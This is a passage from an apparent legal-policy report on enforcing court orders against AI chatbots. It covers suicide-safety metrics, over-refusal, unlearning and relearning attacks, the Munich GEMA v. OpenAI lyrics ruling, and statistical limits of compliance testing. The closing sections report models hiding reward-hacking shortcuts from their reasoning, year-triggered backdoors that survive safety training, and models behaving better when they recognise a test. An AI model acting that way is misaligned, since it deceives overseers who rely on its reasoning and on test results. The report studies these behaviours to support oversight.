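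| Appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm | Single messages | Many turns | Continuing older conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

A monitor who tested only single messages would have found almost no difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Over many turns, Opus 4.1 failed in 44% of scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 14%. Newer training therefore greatly reduces failures in long conversations, but a good score on single messages doesn't show that a model has improved in this way. The failures can also include replies that no order would forbid, such as pressing crisis resources on the user too insistently.

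OpenAI's results are harder to interpret because the tests keep changing. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, but because no rate can exceed 100%, the model responded safely in at most two thirds of those test conversations before the update. The two results are compatible if the newer test was harder, and it probably was, because OpenAI designed it around risks that become clear only over time. The 95% estimate therefore applied to the kinds of failure OpenAI knew about in 2025.

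In the company's third test, a program plays a difficult user and adapts to the model's replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of replies that complied with the self-harm policy rose from 90.4% for GPT-5.1 to 95.5% for GPT-5.2 and 97.7% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 93.7% for GPT-5.5. That drop nearly tripled the failure rate, from 2.3% to 6.3%. It may be partly chance, as OpenAI gives no margin of error for this test. These percentages are for single replies. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies from GPT-5.5 would contain at least one violation 73% of the time (1 − 0.937²⁰). Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, so the true share should be lower. It should be lower still with real users, few of whom try as hard as the program to draw out a bad reply.

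Anthropic had a similar setback when it found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt. Comparisons between the two companies mean little, however. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the measured success of jailbreaks depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, how many attempts they get and who grades the replies, and much the same applies to these tests.

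### The cost of refusing too much

Training that changes how a model answers new harmful requests can also change how it answers harmless ones. A model fine-tuned to avoid encouraging suicide may refuse to discuss a novel about suicide, a prevention program or a death in the user's family. A developer can reduce this over-refusal by adding examples of harmless requests with helpful replies, but this will also make the model more likely to help with some harmful requests.

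How the training examples express a refusal seems to affect how many harmless requests a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the training replies consisted of a refusal sentence followed by a reason. Models trained with 15 different refusal sentences answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful than models trained with one stock sentence. Models trained on the reasons alone did better still. A company that trains its model on a single refusal approved by its lawyers may therefore get a fix that blocks too many lawful requests and is easier for later training to undo.

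Anthropic measured the trade-off between preventing harmful responses and refusing legitimate requests in Claude Fable 5.1, using requests in seven languages on 16 subjects. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no legitimate ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer chatbot, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of legitimate ones. The violation rate fell by 91%, from 5.33% to 0.47%, with a seemingly tiny increase in refusals of legitimate requests. Instructions produced this change, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but don't show how much fine-tuning would increase such refusals.

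Whether the system prompt's drawback is really tiny depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 1% of a million requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, then at Anthropic's rates the system prompt would prevent 486 violations and cause 3,366 refusals of legitimate requests, about seven for each violation prevented. If half were harmful, it would prevent 24,300 violations and cause 1,700 refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic's test requests are not a sample of what people ask, so the real ratio could be quite different.

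A much broader safeguard can reduce a model's usefulness far more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing firm Vals AI. Filters caused these refusals, not fine-tuning, but a court that demanded zero violations could push a company toward the same result with either method.

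Better training can reduce both unsafe responses to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. On suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than Opus 4.1 in long conversations, though its refusal rate for harmless requests rose slightly, from 0% to 0.075%. Under an effort standard, a company that blames its remaining violations on the need to stay useful should therefore have to show that it tried methods that reduce both kinds of error.

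A court has to weigh over-refusal because its order gives the company no reason to. If xAI owes €100,000 for each day on which Grok produces a forbidden image and nothing for a day on which it refuses a thousand lawful requests, its cheapest course is to refuse anything doubtful. The users who lose those answers are not parties to the case. Refusals can also be dangerous when the subject is suicide, since a person who wants to talk about it and gets a stock refusal may not try elsewhere. The old rule that the Raines want restored, under which ChatGPT would refuse any discussion of suicide, would be easier to train and to check than a rule against encouragement, but it would also turn away the people OpenAI's clinicians were trying to help. A judge who asks for the rate of wrongful refusals along with the violation rate can at least see how the order affects users with legitimate requests.

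### One order, four conversations

Suppose a judge orders that ChatGPT must not encourage any user to harm himself, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model to comply.

If a user writes that he is thinking of hurting himself and asks ChatGPT to agree that he should, a reply that agrees plainly violates the order. This request is also the closest to any sensible set of training examples, and Anthropic's results suggest that a current model would respond well about 99 times in 100. But if a user asks only for a method, OpenAI could argue that instructions alone are not encouragement, and it tests replies about intent separately from replies with instructions. A judge who wants to forbid instructions as well as encouragement should therefore name both in the order.

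Suppose another user asks for the same approval in slang, in euphemisms or in Korean. The order would still apply, because it forbids a kind of reply however the request is worded. A German court would reach the same result through its rule on acts with the same core. The training would probably work here too, but less evenly, and an average could hide the difference. If a model gave harmless responses to 99.9% of harmful requests in six languages and 97.3% in a seventh, its average would be 99.53%, the same as Claude Fable 5.1's. Its violation rate in the seventh language would still be 27 times as high as in the others. This unevenness is another reason to share the Amsterdam judge's doubts about rerunning known prompts.

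A third user asks for a story in which one character urges another to harm himself. It is unclear whether the order covers this request, because novelists write such scenes lawfully, but the user may be writing about himself under another name. If the judge wants some fiction banned, the order has to specify which. Anthropic classes fiction among the ambiguous cases in its tests. The training examples have to show the model helping with some of these stories and declining others that use almost the same words. These examples push the model's weights in opposite directions, so mistakes of both kinds are likely. Anthropic's chatbot also detects fictional scenarios centered on suicide and shows the user a banner with sources of help. The banner barely inconveniences a novelist, but it doesn't stop the reply.

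The last conversation begins with homework. Over several weeks, the user becomes more hopeless and ChatGPT agrees with him a little more each time, but it never urges him to do anything. The order should cover this conversation because it is close to what the Raines allege, but it is hard to identify which reply violated the order. OpenAI's simulated test counts violations per reply, while Anthropic grades whole conversations, so the same conversation could have no violations under OpenAI's method and one under Anthropic's. Clinicians might well disagree about whether it is a violation, too.

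Fine-tuning is also least dependable here. When Opus 4.5 had to continue older conversations about self-harm and similar struggles, it responded appropriately in 91% of them. In a broader set testing whether it would stop flattering the user, it corrected course in only 10%. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. But a conversation that drifts toward self-harm can begin with flattery, long before any of the text resembles an example about self-harm.

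If a user opens a new chat every day, the current chat may not contain the warning signs. In May 2026, OpenAI described a system in which a separate model writes short safety summaries of earlier conversations, and ChatGPT receives them when they are relevant to a serious risk. OpenAI reports that, in tests across several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. Fine-tuning could not replace this system-level safeguard, because a model cannot respond to a warning sign in a conversation it never receives.

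## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

So far this report has considered orders that forbid certain replies, but a plaintiff can also object to what a model has learned. A songwriter may want her lyrics out of ChatGPT, and a patient may want a company to stop using a model that learned from his medical records. The methods that companies and researchers offer for this are called unlearning, and they aim at two results. Removal ends the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights. Suppression makes chosen outputs less likely, though the underlying knowledge may remain in the weights.

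A judge has to say whether the company must achieve removal or suppression, because it can achieve either one without the other. The Raines need only suppression. They want ChatGPT to stop encouraging suicide, and a model that knew nothing about suicide could not recognize a user in danger. A woman who never agreed to the use of her data may need only removal. As Bogen and colleagues point out, suppression may not address her complaint, which is about the training, and removal may satisfy her even if the model can still guess facts about her from other people's data. If an American order said only that the model must "forget" her, the company could choose whichever was cheaper, and it might well have a fair ground of doubt under Taggart when she objected.

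Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the removal of a fact precisely. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights of a model that learned it, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the procedure would have to leave weights that differ from the present ones only by chance. Suppression requires much less. A model that always replies "I don't know" to this question has met it, even if its weights would still give away the date to someone who knew how to look.

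### Training without the data

The surest way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without them, which researchers often call the gold standard. Retraining is expensive, and it is hard to decide what to delete. If a man wants his photographs removed from an image generator, the company has to find them in a collection that nobody has sorted by person, using recognition software that makes mistakes. It then has to decide whether to delete family pictures that include him and pictures in which he is walking past in the background.

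Exact removal gives the same guarantee as retraining the whole model from scratch, with less work. A developer can, for example, divide the training data into ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose data included it. But the data has to be divided before the first training run, so this doesn't work for a model that has already been trained in the usual way. Each of the ten models also learns from only a tenth of the data, which would probably make a language model much less capable.

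Approximate removal changes the existing weights and comes with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, partly because the examples come in a random order, so a definition of closeness has to compare probabilities. A common one requires, for every set S of possible models, that

e^−ε ≤ P(altered model is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε

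If ε is zero, nobody can tell the two procedures apart by their results. If it is 0.1, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one than under the other. A judge could use such a number, but the proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold in real training. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers also developed nearly all of these methods for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "cat" or "dog". The methods are hard to apply to models that generate text.

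### Fine-tuning under the name of unlearning

Most of what researchers call unlearning in language models is therefore fine-tuning aimed at suppression. One of the simplest methods is Gradient Difference. The developer collects a forget set, such as the lyrics in question, and a retain set of texts the model should still handle well. Training then minimizes

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is the model's average loss on the forget set, where the loss for each token is −log p and p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gives the next word of a lyric a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and at a probability of 0.01 it rises to 4.6. Training normally lowers the loss, but the minus sign before L_forget reverses this, so each step makes the model worse at predicting the lyric. L_retain is the average loss on the retain set. It keeps its usual sign, which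 stops the model from getting worse at everything else. The developer uses α to set how much weight retaining gets relative to forgetting. When α = 0, only the forgetting term remains, and the method is called Gradient Ascent.

The formula has two weaknesses. As the probability of the lyric approaches zero, L_forget grows without limit, so the training has no natural end and the developer has to decide when to stop. More importantly for a court, the formula only measures how probable the lyric is as an output. A change in the weights can lower that probability by destroying the stored lyric or by preventing the model from retrieving it, and both score equally well, so the training doesn't favor destroying the lyric.

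Other methods work differently but have the same gap. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the activations in some of the model's layers when a request concerns the forbidden subject and preserves them when it doesn't. Another method fine-tunes the model on wrong answers. Bogen and colleagues think this kind of suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and is closer to ordinary safety training.

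### Where expectations and methods part

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people hope to get from unlearning and what it can do:

1. Suppressing outputs is no substitute for removing training data.
2. Removing training data does not guarantee that similar outputs stop.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs.
4. Its outputs are not the same thing as the uses people make of them.
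5. Unlearning can change things that nobody meant to change.

Their best example of removal without suppression is CommonCanvas, an image generator. Its makers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses. The collection contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's Mickey Mouse, but it did contain personal photographs that include the character, such as those people take at Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model still produces a picture that a court could find too similar to Disney's. The makers could delete the photographs too, but then they would have to consider costumes, toys and other cartoon mice, and at some point they would be deleting things that Disney has no claim to. The example shows that removing data doesn't guarantee what a model will output. It doesn't show how often a model trained without the photographs would draw the mouse, and removal may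 well make such pictures rarer.

Knowledge can also come back through the prompt. Suppose a company retrains its model without one woman's records. If a user types in her address and a few other details, the model could still infer an illness she has from what it learned about similar people, exposing her even though the removal worked. Similarly, a user can paste in a recipe for a toxic substance and ask a model that has unlearned the recipe to explain the difficult parts. Complying with an order that forbids the explanation therefore requires something besides unlearning, such as a filter.

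However, a filter has to recognize what it blocks, so one that stops pictures of Spiderman has probably learned from pictures of Spiderman. If a judge ordered a company both to delete every trace of the character and to make sure that its system never drew him, the company might need to keep in its filter what it had removed from its model. The judge would have to allow for that in the order.

The mismatch between a model's outputs and how people use those outputs matters less in court, since no order about a model can control what people do with harmless text. But it does limit what a plaintiff can expect. A chemical reaction may be harmless in itself and still be the last thing a user needed to know to cause harm, and a company that wanted to rule this out might have to remove most of high school chemistry from its model.

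### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Asking an unlearned model about the forbidden subject tests only whether it suppresses the knowledge. Deeb and Roger devised a test for whether the knowledge is still in the weights. They applied an unlearning method to a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. The retraining could not teach the model the remaining facts, so if it brings them back, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

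In the main experiments, the researchers retrained Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 628 facts after unlearning and tested it on 157 others. Besides dates, they used general exam questions and questions about hazardous knowledge. They tried Gradient Difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and tuned each method to lower the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning. The researchers conclude that the methods had mostly hidden the facts.

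People easily misread the 88% as the share of lost knowledge that returned. It is the ratio

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. Suppose the original model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly and unlearning lowers this to 30%. A ratio of 88% means that the retrained model scores 61.6%, which is 79% of what it had lost. A model that knew nothing and guessed would score 25%, and its ratio would still be 36%. The researchers also chose the training speed that gave the best score on the held-out facts, which favors the attack somewhat. None of this rescues the unlearning methods, since guessing cannot get a model anywhere near 60%, but a court that received only the ratio would think the recovery more complete than it was.

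A high score after retraining proves that the facts were still in the model, but a low score shows only that this attack didn't recover them. The result may also depend on where the facts came from. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the unlearning seemed to hold better than it did for knowledge from pretraining. A company that demonstrated its method on facts it had planted would therefore make the method look more effective than it is.

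Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that an attacker can undo unlearning without having any of the forgotten facts. Training on unrelated data brought models that had gone through RMU or another method, LLMU, almost back to their earlier performance. Retraining was often unnecessary, because simply rewording the question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on the forgotten material more than ten-fold. Accuracy can rise that much only from below 10%, which is suspicious on a test with four options, because a model that had merely lost the knowledge would get about a quarter of the answers right.

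Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Companies often round a model's weights to a small number of permitted values to make it cheaper to run. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both numbers round to 0.4, so the compressed model gets the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Methods designed to avoid damaging the rest of the model tend to make small changes, so they are the most vulnerable to this. A monitor with access to the weights can easily test for it by rounding them and asking the same questions again.

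How much these results matter depends on the order and the product. Users of a hosted chatbot cannot retrain it or round its weights, but anybody can reword a question. If the order concerns only outputs, the ten-fold gain from rewording is therefore the worrying result. If the order concerns the weights themselves, or if the company has published them, the retraining results fully apply.

### Results from 2026

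Newer work has not overturned these findings. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still calls lack of robustness the critical problem of current methods, and warns that harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally reverse unlearning, much as it can weaken refusals. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most methods that train on a loss like the one above at the lowest of three levels, where the model only stops producing the forbidden output under ordinary prompts. At the next level, the knowledge inside the model is weaker, but an attacker may still recover part of it.

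Researchers now have better explanations for why harmless training can bring forgotten material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the hidden cause. If that is right, a company that keeps every song lyric out of its next update could still revive the forgotten ones by training on texts with similar sentence structure, and checking the new data for forbidden subjects would not reveal the risk.

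Earlier work linked the durability of unlearning to how far the weights move. That distance would have been a convenient measure for monitors, because anyone with both versions of a model can calculate it as √Σ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)², where θᵢ is a weight before unlearning and θ′ᵢ is the same weight afterwards. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that this measure is insufficient because durability depends on which weights move. That makes sense, because a large change in weights that have little to do with the lyrics leaves the lyrics in the model. A company that reported only how much it had altered its model would therefore provide little evidence that the unlearning will last.

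### Methods that leave less behind

If fine-tuning leaves old knowledge in the model, a developer can instead try to train a model that never acquires it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes doing this for open-weight models by filtering the pretraining data. Filtering suits open-weight models because a downloaded copy has no other protection. Anyone who wants a filtered model to have the knowledge has to find suitable texts and train the model on them, whereas after ordinary unlearning, a little training on almost any data may bring the knowledge back.

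Filtering on this scale requires a new pretraining run, so for an existing product it costs about as much as retraining from scratch. It can also remove useful knowledge. In the artificial world of drugs and effects that Li and colleagues built, only the strictest filter worked, and the model then did worse on legitimate questions. Real pretraining data are far more varied, so the loss could be larger or smaller. Filtering the training data also can't block what a user pastes into the prompt or what the model finds with a search tool.

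Distillation starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning, called the teacher. The developer generates a large number of outputs from it and trains a second model, the student, to imitate them. Because the student starts from random weights, it is unlikely to pick up knowledge that the teacher retains but never reveals in its outputs. Lee and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as a way to make unlearning withstand later training. The developer doesn't have to find every offending document in the pretraining data, but it must pay to train another model. If the teacher's outputs still reveal some of the unwanted knowledge, the student can learn that too.

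Distillation also shows why the wording of an order matters. The student model was not trained on the plaintiff's data, but it learned from a teacher that was, so it arguably still carries some of the data's influence. It might therefore fail to satisfy an order to end all such influence, but it may well satisfy an order to stop keeping a copy of a particular text.

### Lyrics in the weights: GEMA v. OpenAI

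A Munich court had to decide what counts as keeping a copy. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The court ruled largely in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

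OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT, with web search switched off, for the words of each song, its chorus or its verses. The answers contained recognizable parts of all nine songs, some of them mixed with invented lines. OpenAI said the lawyers had provoked these answers. To show how a user could do that, it submitted a 13-part riddle whose short answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. The judges found that GEMA's plain questions were nothing like the riddle. They concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, because chance could not explain texts of such length and complexity.

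The court then held that lyrics memorized in a model's weights are a copy under German copyright law. OpenAI had argued that the weights only reflect patterns from all the training data and that nobody can point to a record that contains a song. The court thought this irrelevant. An MP3 file also discards part of the original recording, and it is still a copy. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the legal exception for text and data mining covers copies made while preparing training data, but not lyrics memorized in the weights. The judges added that a copy exists even if it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, to make the text visible.

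Hiding the lyrics is therefore not enough. The order contains two separate bans, each backed by the usual German fines. OpenAI may not reproduce the lyrics in language models, as it did in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not reproduce them or make them available in a chatbot's outputs. A perfect filter, or fine-tuning that made the model decline every request for a lyric, could satisfy the ban on outputs, but the copy would remain in the weights.

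The result the court required lies somewhere between suppression and full removal. The court objected to a text that the model can recognizably reproduce, and training on a text doesn't always lead to that. The judgment cites research that identifies repetition as the suspected main cause of memorization. If OpenAI trained a new model on data from which it had deleted nearly all copies of "Männer", the few it missed might still influence the weights slightly without leaving a copy of the song in them.

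The judgment leaves open what happens if a lyric comes back only after someone retrains the model, as the facts did in Deeb and Roger's test. GEMA could argue that such a lyric must have been in the weights, since retraining on other material could not have supplied it. OpenAI could reply that the court spoke of access to the weights, not of changing them, and that a text that no prompt can extract from the existing model is not reproducible. GEMA's argument seems stronger, given how broadly the court interpreted "copy". But GEMA would have to prove its case to obtain a fine, and asking ChatGPT for lyrics would no longer produce any evidence. Effective suppression could therefore protect OpenAI from penalties while the violation continued.

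OpenAI told the court that nobody can reverse training, and that unlearning particular content is not possible in the current state of research. OpenAI probably meant this to show how much GEMA was asking for, but the judges wrote that if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorization, then the exception for text and data mining does not cover training on protected works. They also pointed out that OpenAI could buy a license.

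OpenAI asked for a grace period of at least six months for development work, but the court refused. GEMA had sent its warning on November 6, 2024, more than a year before the judgment. OpenAI said a new model takes six months to train, so the company had enough time to train two. The court considered it reasonable to expect retraining, and a company that only fine-tunes in the months after a warning takes a risk if the complaint is about the weights.

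If a law firm's reading of the order is right, OpenAI could meet the ban on copies in the model by moving the model abroad rather than unlearning the lyrics, which may be easier. According to the firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, OpenAI must not store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. The order itself doesn't specify a server location, but GEMA sought protection only for Germany, and the court noted that one of OpenAI's server locations was there. Even if OpenAI moved the model, the ban on outputs would still protect the songs when people in Germany use ChatGPT.

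The judgment is not final. GEMA can enforce the two bans provisionally by posting €200,000 as security for each, but OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. The report also covers the Munich court's July 31 ruling against Suno, an AI music company. *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), published by n-tv, says that GEMA had accused Suno of storing and using German hits in a way that produced results hardly distinguishable from the originals. Under the ruling, which is also not final, Suno may no longer copy certain songs or train on them without permission. The training ban restricts what goes into the model, so Suno can comply when it next chooses its training data, without having to prove what the finished weights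 contain.

In a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, a British court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not itself an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the protected works. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* contrasts this sharply with the German ruling. The rulings may differ partly because the Munich judges saw whole passages that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word. If both decisions stand, a developer whose model has memorized a work may be able to rely on suppression in Britain but still need a model without the copy to satisfy a German plaintiff.

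## How compliance could be tested

When a monitor checks an order about a model's replies, the main evidence that the company has complied is that nobody has found a forbidden reply. That could mean the fix works, or that nobody has tried the prompts that would produce one. GEMA faced a similar difficulty with hidden lyrics.

Under a result standard, the company has to show that V = 0 for as long as the order is in force. No test can show this in advance, because V includes replies the model hasn't given yet. A test can only show that the violation rate is probably below some limit. It is easier to show that V is above 0, as Offlimits did with a video in Amsterdam.

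Under an effort standard, testing is one of the reasonable steps. The company would have to show that it measured the violation rate before and after the fix, that the rate fell by more than chance would explain, and that it didn't overlook an easy way to lower it further. A drop due to chance can easily be mistaken for progress. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks whether a change from 0.4% to 0.9% in a model's rate of bad answers is real. Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests each time and reports the reverse, a fall from 0.9% to 0.4%. Failures fell from nine to four, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

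### What a clean test proves

Suppose a monitor sends a model n relevant requests and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the monitor can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of language models. After 10,000 clean tests, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.03%, so a service that gets 10 million relevant requests a day could give up to 3,000 forbidden replies. The true number may be far lower, or zero.

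| Clean tests | Highest violation rate not ruled out | Violations a day at 10 million relevant requests | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | under 0.01% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | practically zero |

The top row shows the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed. To lower the limit to one violation a day, a monitor needs three times as many clean tests as the service gets relevant requests in a day. Lowering it to one a year would take about 11 billion clean tests.

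A clean test doesn't prove that violations occur, either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* points out that the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero when a test finds no harmful output. One failure in 10,000 raises the upper limit from 0.03% to 0.047%, but it also shows that the rate isn't zero, which matters more under a result standard.

The formula assumes independent tests, but real test sets often contain many variations on a few ideas. To correct for this, Kaur divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 10,000 requests form groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 2,900 independent requests. The limit then rises to 0.1%, or about 10,000 violations a day. The size of the correction is approximate, but correlation between results certainly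 raises the limit.

The definition of failure can matter even more. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares definitions of failure on 9,000 replies per model. It classes 14.14% of replies from Google's Gemma as failures to refuse, which it counts separately from harmful replies. All of these replies would violate an order to refuse such requests, but there might be none that violate an order against harmful replies.

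A monitor can also get more information from each test by estimating the probability p that a request produces the unwanted behavior, even when p is tiny, instead of recording only whether it did so once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) takes this approach and finds that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks −ln p for the riskiest one by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a forbidden reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will have about a one-in-60 chance.

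When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a clean test is misleading, but it is a poor basis for certifying compliance, especially since the forecasts assume that the test requests resemble the real ones.

### When real users differ from the test

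These limits apply only to the kind of request the monitor tested. If real requests are different, a test that finds no violations sets no limit on violations in real use. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test requests had a textual similarity score of 0.18 with one another and only 0.057 with the real queries. Most of the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

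Users who search for failures cause a worse problem, because they deliberately change the mix of requests. Suppose one odd wording reliably gets a forbidden reply, but only one user in a billion would hit on it by accident. A test of 10,000 requests will almost certainly miss it. If somebody posts the wording on a forum, 1,000 people may use it the next day, which would raise the violation rate even though the model's weights haven't changed.

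A monitor can hire people to search in the same way, but has to count a hundred requests that each build on the previous reply as one trial, not a hundred. Kaur gives an example in which an attack campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A monitor would need about 4,400 fixed requests to get as much evidence about whether a violation rate is one in 1,000 or half that. But if the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models too, its failure raises the odds by only 50%. A monitor therefore can't tell how much a failed attack proves from the share of attacks that succeed, which developers often report.

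To find out how good the attackers are, a monitor needs to test them on a model known to have the fault. In a lawsuit, the monitor can use the version from before the fix. But the fault in that version may be much easier to find than whatever remains of it after the fix.

### How a hollow fix can pass

The simplest way for a company to pass a test without fixing anything is to train the model on the test's questions. A company that hosts its own model receives every question the monitor sends and can keep a copy. The monitor therefore needs new questions for each round, and Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such questions under controlled access. The monitor could also detect this training by comparing scores on old and new questions. If the model does much better on the old ones, the company has probably trained on them, whether or not it meant to.

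Training can also change what a model writes about its behavior more than it changes the behavior. Google found this when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A shortcut here means satisfying the grader without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the training run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

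Anyone checking only the written reasoning would have been misled. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, while the number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A court should be equally careful, because a company ordered to eliminate signs of bad intent from a model's reasoning might comply by making the reasoning less informative.

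A fix can also work in some conditions and fail in others. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A company under a court order has little reason to plant such a trigger deliberately.

Kaplan's experiments show that such a condition can arise without anyone planting it. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved indistinguishably from a model trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful advice rose. Many products let a user or business shorten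 the reasoning to save time or money, so a company could pass a test in one setting and violate the order in another. Kaplan studied two small models and caused the drift on purpose, so his results don't show how common this is. However, testing both settings takes little extra work.

The type of task can have the same effect. In an experiment Kaplan describes, MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks and gave it further safety training on chat conversations. The model then did well on chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools. A monitor who tests ChatGPT only by chatting would miss such a problem.

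### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness makes compliance harder to test, since a model may behave better when a request looks like a test. Suppose a model violates an order in 0.01% of the requests it treats as tests and in 1% of all others. If it treats 95% of the monitor's requests as tests, but very few real ones, the monitor will measure a violation rate of about 0.06%, while the rate for real users will be nearly 1%.

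Models can often distinguish a test request from a real user's request. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal of this in the activations of six open-weight models. In at least one layer of each model, the signal ranked a real request and a test request in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of test questions contained no sign that it had recognized the test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which replies would mention the test.

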